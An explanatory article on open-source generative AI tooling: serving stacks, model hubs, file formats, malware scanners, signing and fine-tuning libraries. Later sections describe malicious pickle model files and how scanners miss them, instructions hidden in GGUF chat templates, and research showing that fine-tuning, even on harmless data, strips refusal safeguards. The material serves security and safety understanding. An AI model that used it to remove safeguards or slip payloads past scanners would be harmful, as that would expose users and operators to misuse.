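# Open-source generative AI tooling, from training libraries to agents, and what it means for safety

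## What the open tooling stack is, and how a request passes through it

Open-source generative AI tooling is the free software that people use to train, adapt, distribute and run models that produce text, images, sound or code. Anyone may download this software, read and change its code, and run it on their own machines. A company, a university or a hobbyist can combine it with downloadable models to run something much like a commercial chatbot without an account at any AI company. Engineers call the collection a stack because each program does one job and passes its result to the next.

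A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted until the model predicted text well. Inference means running the trained model. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete.

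The hardware needed to run a model depends largely on its number of weights. Memory in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight, so 40 billion weights take up about 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 20 gigabytes at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits (quantization) loses some accuracy but often allows a model to run on a desktop machine instead of a data-centre one.

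Other programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. OpenAI's format has become the common one. *The State of Open Source Generative AI for Developers* (Mainardi, 2024) found that open inference software already offered APIs more or less compatible with it. A developer can therefore often move an application from a commercial model to a self-run one by changing a web address, a model name and an access key.

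### Open-weight models and open-source software

People use "open-source AI" for both models and tools, but it helps to distinguish the two. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may have kept the training data and training code private. For that reason, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) prefer the broader word "open" to "open source" in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*.

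Most of the tools in Mainardi's survey carry the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow any use, including commercial use. Some model developers use the same licences, while others write their own. For example, Meta's licences for its Llama models prohibit certain uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

Models and tools also differ in who makes them. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Mainardi cites more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1, a purchase of up to $640 million. The tools, by contrast, are built from small contributions by hundreds of people, many of whom work for competing companies.

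For safety, the most important difference between server software and models is the risk they carry. A flaw in server software may let an intruder in, but the maintainers can publish a fix for operators to install. A model may also help a user do harm. Its developer can publish a more cautious version but cannot alter or recall copies people have already downloaded.

### The layers, from the hardware up

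The bottom layer consists of processors, usually GPUs (chips first designed for graphics), and the software that drives them. Nvidia's software is CUDA, which is not open source, and AMD's is ROCm. PyTorch, a library for computing with large arrays of numbers, sits above this layer. The PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the library, describes it as the common interface through which the inference server vLLM supports chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel and Amazon.

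Training libraries are built on PyTorch. Transformers, from the company Hugging Face, contains the code that defines the structure of most published models. DeepSpeed spreads training over many chips, and TRL handles fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers upload the finished weights to a model hub, a site that stores and distributes them. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub, and Alibaba runs another called ModelScope.

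An inference server loads the weights and answers requests over a network. vLLM and SGLang are built for data centres with many simultaneous users. llama.cpp and Ollama are built for laptops and single machines, and Ollama also makes models easy to install. Where several applications share several models, a gateway such as LiteLLM, agentgateway or Agent Router sits in front of the servers, holds the access keys and routes each request.

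The next layer is orchestration frameworks such as LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, which join model calls to document search and ordinary code. Agent wrappers such as goose and OpenHands are at the top. They run a model in a loop and carry out the actions specified in its output. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

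Image generation has its own set of tools. Most image models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's description. Hugging Face's Diffusers library supplies the code for those steps, much as Transformers does for text. ComfyUI presents the process as a diagram with one box per operation (load a model, encode the description, remove noise, enlarge the result) and then runs it. Text servers are also starting to support image models. In November, the vLLM (2026) blog announced support for H3-Image and reported that it generates a 4K picture in 0.87 seconds on Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware.

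### One question, from end to end

Suppose a surveying firm with thirty staff wants an assistant that answers from its own contracts, reports and letters. An IT contractor sets it up on one machine in the office and picks a modest-sized open-weight model, such as Flint. Flint has 40 billion weights and, by vLLM's figures, produces about 500 tokens a second for a single user on one GPU.

Before a user asks a question, a script converts the files to plain text, cuts the text into passages and sends each passage to an embedding model, as Mainardi describes it. This small model turns text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The script stores each passage with its vector in a vector database such as Chroma or Qdrant.

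An employee now types: how much notice must we give the laboratory that tests our soil samples? The firm's application, which the contractor built with LangChain, receives the question and has the embedding model turn it into a vector *q*. The database compares *q* with the vector *d* of every passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

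A value near 1 means that the texts are about similar things. The database returns, say, the five closest passages. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and with it the firm doesn't need to train the model on its files.

The application then assembles a single request from a system prompt (standing instructions, here to answer only from the passages and to name the file), the five passages, and the question. It sends the request to the gateway with an access key. The gateway checks the key, counts the tokens against the firm's budget, logs the request and forwards it to vLLM. There, a chat template turns the request into one long string, the tokenizer turns the string into perhaps 3,000 tokens, and the model runs on the GPU through PyTorch and the driver. The answer returns as text along the same path, and the employee reads "sixty days" and the name of a contract.

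If the employee then asks the assistant to file the notice, the model can only output a tool call, a structured request for other software to act. The agent wrapper carries out the request with whatever permissions the contractor gave it.

| Part | Who wrote it | What the contractor decided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and PyTorch | Nvidia; PyTorch's contributors | Which versions to install |
| Weights | The model's developer | Which model, and how far to quantize it |
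| vLLM | vLLM's contributors | Network address, length limits, whether to require a key |
| Gateway | The gateway project's contributors | Keys, budgets, what to log |
| LangChain application and database | Their contributors, plus the contractor's own code | System prompt, which files to include |
| Agent wrapper and tools | The wrapper's contributors and the authors of each tool | Which actions to allow |

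The firm itself runs every row, though probably nobody on its staff could explain more than one or two of them. This makes errors hard to trace, and the employee sees the same confident sentence whatever the cause. "Sixty days" may be wrong because the database returned an old contract, the template did not suit the model, heavy quantization damaged the weights, or the model itself made a mistake.

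### The same question to a closed provider

If the contractor had chosen a closed provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the files, the database and the LangChain application could have stayed the same. Only the last stage would change, with the assembled request, including the passages, leaving the building for the provider's data centre.

One company then controls the accounts, filters, logs and shut-off. The firm must register, pay and accept terms of use before it gets a key. François and colleagues note that most closed models come with built-in safety mechanisms, such as filters on inputs and outputs or automatic rewriting of prompts, while developers who use open models have to find and add their own. The company can also keep logs, which allow its staff to notice patterns across many customers. It can cancel one key, or withdraw or change a model for everyone at once.

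In the firm's own system, all four exist only if the contractor installs them. The gateway can issue keys and keep logs, and the contractor can add a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. But the logs cover only one office, and the contractor can also switch the filter off. Neither the model's developer nor the maintainers of vLLM receive the question. If the firm used its assistant for fraud, nobody outside the firm could notice from the model traffic or stop the model from running.

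A closed provider's control also has gaps. People steal keys and open accounts under false names, and the provider never learns what the customer does with an answer. François and colleagues go further and argue that openness can improve safety, because outsiders can examine the models and many groups can build safeguards for their own languages and circumstances. Their paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University convened on the premise that openness helps, so it presents that side's case. Whoever makes it, the argument depends on whether thousands of separate operators, most of them as busy as the surveying firm, install the safeguards and keep them up to date.

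Many users of open-weight models fall between the two arrangements because they pay a hosting company to run the model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A host has customer accounts, can keep logs and can cut a customer off, but the customer can then run the same weights through another host or on their own hardware.

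### Who maintains the projects

Much of the core code belongs to two foundations under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after large open-source projects. According to its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, the PyTorch Foundation hosts six projects as of summer 2026: PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray (which distributes work over many machines), Helion (for writing fast GPU code) and Safetensors (a file format for weights). The PyTorch Foundation says that hosted projects adopt its open governance model, while other projects in its "ecosystem" govern themselves.

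The younger Agentic AI Foundation covers the upper layers. It began in December 2025 with three contributions: MCP from Anthropic, goose from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, from OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). Its *Projects* page now lists ten, including Agent Skills, the gateways agentgateway and Agent Router, and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. The foundation had 305 member organisations by October 2026. Its director, Mazin Gilbert, said in an announcement that members want to know who is accountable when an agent "acts on their behalf" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Although a shared protocol can record which agent did what, it cannot by itself settle who pays for any damage.

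llama.cpp took another route. Its author, Georgi Gerganov, released it in March 2023 as a way to run a model on a MacBook, with a note that he had "hacked" it together in an evening, as Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls. In February 2026 Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face. The company's announcement, Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), promised that they would go on spending all their time on the project.

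Investors have meanwhile funded start-ups built around both of the big data-centre servers. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reported that Inferact raised the money at an $800 million valuation, and that its founders include the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, whose laboratory first developed vLLM in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) reported that RadixArk, whose team includes developers of SGLang, raised $100 million from backers including Nvidia's venture fund and AMD. So a foundation may hold a project while a company with its own commercial plans employs many of the people who write it.

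vLLM changes quickly. The release notes for *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, list 594 commits (individual changes to the code) from 277 contributors, 91 of them new. Kevin Luu, an engineer at Inferact, reports 1,918 commits in June and more than 5.6 million installations a month. The people thanked for work on testing in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) come from about a dozen companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Meta and Red Hat. The project releases a new version every two weeks, so an operator who keeps up takes in more than a thousand changes a month from people they don't know.

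Most of these changes are improvements, and the testing is extensive, but some faults get through. Version 0.20.0, in May 2026, needed two emergency patches within days. One fault broke a model on certain Nvidia chips when operators split it across several chips, and the other badly slowed a different model. Luu says the faults got through because no test at the time ran those models from end to end on that hardware. The project now runs such tests every night on 17 combinations of model and hardware, though it supports more than a thousand model designs.

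### Why people use it, and how far behind it is

Cost is one reason. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found Chinese open-weight models far cheaper to use than leading American ones. A firm that runs its own server pays for hardware and electricity rather than by the token, which favours heavy, steady use. For occasional use, a closed provider may well be cheaper.

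Another reason to use open models is privacy. The Agentic AI Foundation blog has guidance for banks and insurers whose production data cannot leave their own secure systems, and for enterprises that want agents to answer questions from sensitive internal records. Researchers need the weights because many experiments on how a model works involve reading or changing its internal numbers, which a closed API does not normally allow. Some operators want a downloaded model because it stays as it is, whereas a closed provider can change or retire a model their business relies on.

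People who use open-weight models give up some capability, though estimates of how much vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The Mozilla report put the Chinese models about four months behind. The gap looks wider for cyber skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. Cloutier and colleagues caution that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, so all of these figures are approximate.

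Even the longest of these lags is short for anyone who relies on a closed provider's controls. A skill that the provider filters today is likely to be available within months in a model that people can run without filters. Some people will lack the hardware to run such a model. Muse Spark Open, which vLLM began to support in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, which take up about 400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. That is far too large for the surveying firm's one machine, but anyone who can rent a server with eight large GPUs can run it.

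## Model files and the hubs that distribute them

The contractor who set up the surveying firm's assistant most likely got Flint from a model hub. A hub keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. Hugging Face runs by far the largest hub, and reported that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models during 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Alibaba's ModelScope had about 80,000 models in mid-2025, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of unsafe model files. Anyone with an account can upload a model, subject to the hub's rules on harmful models.

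### From repository to running model

A visitor to a repository first sees the model card, where the uploader describes the model, its uses and its limits. The repository also holds the weights, usually split over several files. A short configuration file lists the type of model, the number of layers and the size of the vectors that pass between them. The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary and often the chat template.

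When the contractor starts the server, the loading library reads the configuration, finds the matching code in Transformers and builds an empty model of the right shape. It then copies each block of weights into place and loads the tokenizer. Unless the contractor specifies a version, the library fetches the newest one, so reinstalling next year may bring in files nobody at the firm has looked at.

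This works only if the library already contains code for that type of model. A developer who invents, say, a new way of representing word order has to publish Python code along with the weights. The user then turns on a setting, called trust_remote_code in Transformers, that lets the library download and run the code. Such code runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so on the firm's machine it could read every contract. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. They also examined some 600 online discussions and found that many developers misunderstood what the setting allows.

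An attacker could publish an altered copy of a popular model, take over a trusted developer's account, or tamper with the files on their way to the user. A stolen account is probably the hardest for a user to notice, because the name and download count are real.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Loading a file of model weights can run code, even if the repository contains no Python files. PyTorch usually saves models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. Most instructions do something simple, such as creating a list or putting a number in it. Others import a function by name and call it, because some objects can't be rebuilt any other way. An attacker can use these instructions to call a function that runs system commands. The commands run during loading,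 before the model produces any text, and the model may work normally afterwards.

Security researchers have warned about this since 2011. According to Kellas and colleagues, researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the user's system, stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain text and lists every array of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. Everything after it is raw numbers. For an array of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, the header points to a stretch of

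4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

and the loader checks that the stretch exists and copies it into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function. A loader may still have ordinary bugs that a malformed file could exploit, but its maintainers can fix those, whereas calling functions is part of how pickle is meant to work. Safetensors protects only the weights, though. If the repository also includes custom code and the user has agreed to run it, that code runs as before.

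GGUF, a file format from the llama.cpp project, dates from August 2023. It puts in one file what other model repositories spread over several. The file starts with the model's settings, the tokenizer's vocabulary and usually the chat template, followed by a list of the arrays and then the weights, which are typically quantized. Someone with a laptop can therefore download one file and start a conversation with the model. GGUF stores data rather than Python instructions, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in the format. However, the chat template is a small script, and someone who alters it can hide instructions to the model there.

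### How common unsafe files are

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories, far below the earlier study's 45%. Both studies covered only models with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but *DITTO*'s repositories all dated from July 2025 to June 2026, while the earlier study included repositories of any age. The lower figure probably means that most people who upload models now choose a safer format, while many older pickle files remain in use. It doesn't show that the share across repositories of all ages fell from 45% to 9%.

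Repositories that use safetensors can still contain pickle files. Developers who convert a model often leave the old file in place for people with older software. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

Files in unsafe formats are usually harmless, which makes malicious uploads hard to count. *4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. But Protect AI, which sells the scanner, flags anything that could run code, whatever its purpose, so the number of malicious models must be smaller, possibly much smaller. Hugging Face's scan had labelled 21 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe",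 but the researchers classed all 21 as benign in their scanner tests. Even so, malicious uploads may be increasing. Kellas and colleagues cite research in which the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year.

### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans every file whenever someone changes a repository, using its own tools, including PickleScan, and Protect AI's scanner. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, visitors see a warning if a scan finds an unsafe file, and the company advises the owner to remove it. People still download such files. One of the 21 "unsafe" files had about 600,000 downloads a month. A file without a label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Qin and colleagues found no valid result for 685 of the 9,544 pickle models in their sample.

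Most scanners read the pickle instructions without running them and check the functions they find against a list. Some use a denylist and flag functions that the scanner's makers consider dangerous, while others use an allowlist and flag everything except functions the makers consider safe.

A denylist is never complete. When Kellas and colleagues tested the scanner ModelScan on 84 malicious models, it missed nine. Five used functions that were not on its list, three loaded the harmful part from elsewhere, and the scanner stopped reading one too soon. An attacker can also package a file so that PyTorch finds the pickle data inside and the scanner does not. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on files of this kind, and none could complete a single scan.

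Stricter lists produce false alarms, because harmless models use many of the same functions as malicious ones. Hugging Face's scanner warns about a popular model from the flair library that picks out names in English text. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and then the library's source code to establish that it was safe. Few users would do that, and after several false alarms they may well stop reading the warnings.

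PyTorch restricts what a file can do as it loads. Since version 2.6, its default loader has refused to call any function outside a short list. This stopped all 84 malicious models tested, but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% had at least one model that this loader could not open. The maintainers of flair have responded by switching the protection off in their library. Kellas and colleagues built a loader, PickleBall, that uses each library's code to create a separate list of allowed functions for that library. It refused fewer harmless models and still stopped every malicious one.

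Scanners' measured error rates vary widely with the test files. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners at eBay on files they made for the test.

| Tool | Tested by | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
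| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 22, no verdict on 48 | 0 of 45, no verdict on 20 |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 60, no verdict on 10 | 50 of 50, no verdict on 15 |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | Varied with the type of attack | 177 of 706 |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0 of 92 | About 0.7% of 959 |

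ModelScan made no mistakes in the eBay test, but it classified only about half of the files. ModelAudit caught every malicious file but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. Lan and colleagues note that those harmless files did contain constructs that can run code, so a cautious company might want the warning anyway. DITTO has the best results in the table. It simulates the loading process and checks which functions the file uses and how it uses them. However, the same team built the scanner and the test set, and attackers have had little time to adapt to DITTO.

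All of these tools look for code. If someone has trained a model to give bad advice on one subject, the fault is in the weights, which the tools cannot distinguish from those of a sound model.

### What a signature proves

A scan also can't tell the contractor whether the files on the firm's machine are the ones that Flint's developer published. Cryptographic signing can. The signer's software first computes a hash of each file, commonly with a method called SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. If a single weight changes, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The software lists the file names and hashes in a manifest *m* and signs it with a private key:

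*m* = [(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))]

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

The signer publishes the manifest and its signature alongside the model. The contractor's software hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the signer's public key. The manifest should include the configuration, the tokenizer and any custom code, because a change to any of them can alter what the model does.

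A model's developer usually signs it. A company can also sign the models its security staff have approved and set its servers to load only those. The Open Source Security Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, publishes a tool for signing models. Signers can use their own key or Sigstore, a service that links the signature to an account, such as a work email address, and records it in a public log.

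A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these files. It does not prove that the model behaves well, because a developer can also sign a model that gives false answers or helps with crimes, or a pickle file containing malicious code. Of the attacks that Siddiq and colleagues describe, signing works best against tampering on the way to the user, though it exposes an altered copy only if the user knows whose signature to expect. It does not help against an account thief who can also sign as the owner.

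A signature also covers only one version of a model. Quantizing Flint changes nearly all of its weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The person who quantized it can sign the result, but users have to trust that this person changed nothing else.

### Who people download from

Many people already rely on such intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, accounts that mainly repackage other developers' models had over 22% of downloads. The most downloaded account, with 16.4%, belonged to a community that prepares models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%.

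Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of these newer models and American developers for 15.8%. Models from users with no stated affiliation made up 33.8%, and those from online groups with no single home country made up 23.8%. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had accounted for 40–60% of downloads.

These shares are counted by uploader, so when volunteers repackage a Qwen model, the downloads count as theirs, not Alibaba's. That may partly explain why Hugging Face gives Chinese models a much higher share, 41% over the year to March 2026. Lambert and Brand (2026) found a trend in the same direction, with total downloads of Chinese open language models overtaking those of American ones in the summer of 2025 and the gap widening since.

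Download totals can mislead too. Alibaba says its models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Fortune, 2026). That is more than Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years, largely because they counted at most one download per user per day. Automated systems inflate totals by fetching the same files repeatedly. For example, vLLM's tests regularly download a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses.

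Even after such corrections, downloads are very concentrated. The 2,875 models that reached the weekly top 200 at least once accounted for 49.6% of the total. (Hugging Face attributes the same percentage to 200 models, which looks like a misreading of this result.) A fault in one of these models, or in a popular repackaged copy, could therefore reach many operators.

### The family tree of models

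Most developers start from somebody else's model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to draw their family trees. A model can descend from another through fine-tuning, quantization, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the original) or a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants over five generations, 18 of them direct offspring. Five of those 18 were fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had offspring of their own. Some family lines on the hub run to nearly 40 generations.

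Documentation gets thinner as models are derived from other models. About 67% of all models have a model card, with a median length of 238 words. When both a parent model and its derivative have cards, the parent's is about twice as long on average. Roughly 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues trace to the software people use for fine-tuning. Derived models sometimes have a different licence from their parent, often a looser one. Fewer original developers now disclose what they trained on. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads that were of models with published training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

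Laufer and colleagues could link two models only if the uploader had recorded the connection. Estimates of a family's size therefore depend on what is counted. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that puts the number at 151,448, with roughly 200 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

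Suppose the contractor had picked a smaller, quantized copy of a Flint model that someone had fine-tuned on legal documents. Its card might contain only a few automatically generated lines and the name of the fine-tuned model. To learn more, the contractor would have to open that model's page, which might not mention Flint or the documents. If the uploader had left out the fine-tuned model's name, the contractor would have only the file name to trace where the copy came from.

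## Training and fine-tuning libraries, and what they do to a model's safeguards

Whoever fine-tuned the Flint copy on legal documents could have done it on one rented GPU with free software that handles nearly all of the engineering. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless and the person doing it only wants better answers about contracts. The contractor would see no sign of this in the downloaded files.

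### How training fits into memory

Training repeats one cycle many times. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. It then computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser, most often Adam, then adjusts the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them to set how far that weight moves.

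| What the GPU stores for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight, so that rounding does not swallow small changes | 4 |
| Adam's average of recent gradients | 4 |
| Adam's average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with 8 billion weights (or parameters, as engineers usually say here) therefore needs

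8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB

which is eight times what it takes to run at 16 bits. Training also needs room for activations, the intermediate results from which the software computes the gradients. These grow with the length and number of texts in a batch. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can't hold all this.

DeepSpeed and PyTorch's own tool, FSDP, solve the problem by sharding, or dividing everything in the table among several GPUs. With eight GPUs, each one stores an eighth, or 16 GB. When the computation reaches a layer, the GPUs send one another their parts of it, so that each briefly has the whole layer, and then delete the parts they received. Each GPU works on different texts. At the end of the cycle, they combine their gradients, and each GPU updates only its own eighth of the weights. This requires very fast connections between the GPUs.

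Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, saves more by leaving the original weights alone:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices and stays frozen. Training adjusts only B and A, two thin matrices whose narrow side has length r, the rank. The constant α sets how strongly the change counts. Suppose W measures 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 16.8 million of its numbers. At rank 16, B measures 4,096 by 16 and A measures 16 by 4,096, so LoRA trains

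2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers

or 0.8% as many. B starts as all zeros, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as its developer left it.

Frozen weights need no gradients or Adam averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, rank-16 adapters on all the attention matrices (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) contain about 13.6 million numbers. At 16 bytes each, these need about 0.2 GB. The frozen weights take 16 GB, or 4 GB if the user quantizes them to 4 bits first. A good gaming GPU can hold that. The finished adapter is a file of a few tens of megabytes, which the user can publish separately or add to W.

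### What the libraries do

Most people who fine-tune models never write these steps themselves. Hugging Face's TRL supplies ready-made training programs. One teaches a model to imitate example answers, another uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and others use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a score determines which kinds become more likely. Axolotl runs TRL and related libraries from a single settings file, where the user names a model, a dataset and a method before starting the run with one command. Unsloth replaces the slowest calculations with custom GPU code, which cuts time and memory use enough for many jobs to fit on one consumer GPU.

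Two other libraries are for bigger jobs. verl, which began at the Chinese company ByteDance, runs reinforcement learning on many GPUs. An inference server such as vLLM generates answers, which verl scores and passes to a training program that updates the weights. Nvidia's Megatron is mainly for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. It can split a single matrix across several GPUs and also place different layers on different GPUs.

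Pretraining a large model is expensive even when the software is free. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how engineers scaled up pretraining for a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the EU, using TorchTitan, a PyTorch library. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model needs 16 terabytes of memory before activations, which is the capacity of 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. Marin, an open research project, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in September. The run relied on computing time donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

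A model's size also gives some protection against misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.AI, argues that only well-resourced groups can fine-tune the largest open-weight models for harm. Full fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open would take about 13 terabytes of memory. But LoRA with 4-bit weights reduces this to a little over 400 GB plus activations, so in principle a rented server that can run the model can also fine-tune it.

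### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining (a planned 18 trillion tokens for Marin's model). Refusal training comes near the end and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to dangerous questions but mostly leaves the knowledge in place.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began each of the pretrained model's answers with an apology and a refusal, that rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only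 needed to make the opening words likely.

The researchers then compared the two versions token by token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and pretrained versions give to the next token x, and D is zero when p and q are identical. In harmful answers, D was large for the first few tokens and small after that. So if an answer doesn't begin with a refusal, the safety-trained model is likely to continue it much as the pretrained one would.

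Qi and colleagues trace the concentration of safeguards in the first few tokens of a model's answer to how the model is trained. The example answers that people write for training don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never goes on to produce harmful content, so training has little to penalise after the opening. Later fine-tuning does the most damage to the model's predictions for those same tokens. In one test, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the predictions for the first few tokens most, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates of the weights.

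One possible fix is to train models on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues found that this made models more robust against several attacks, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

The concern that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023). Its best-known result involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised the model's rate of seriously harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful intent, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3%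 to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Most runs used LoRA at rank 16 on just 1,600 examples.

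The type of data mattered a great deal. Three of the datasets, including Alpaca, contained varied instructions with helpful answers, while the other two contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the models complied with and gives a range for the repeated LoRA runs.

| Model | Before | After varied instructions | After mathematics or medical questions |
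|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

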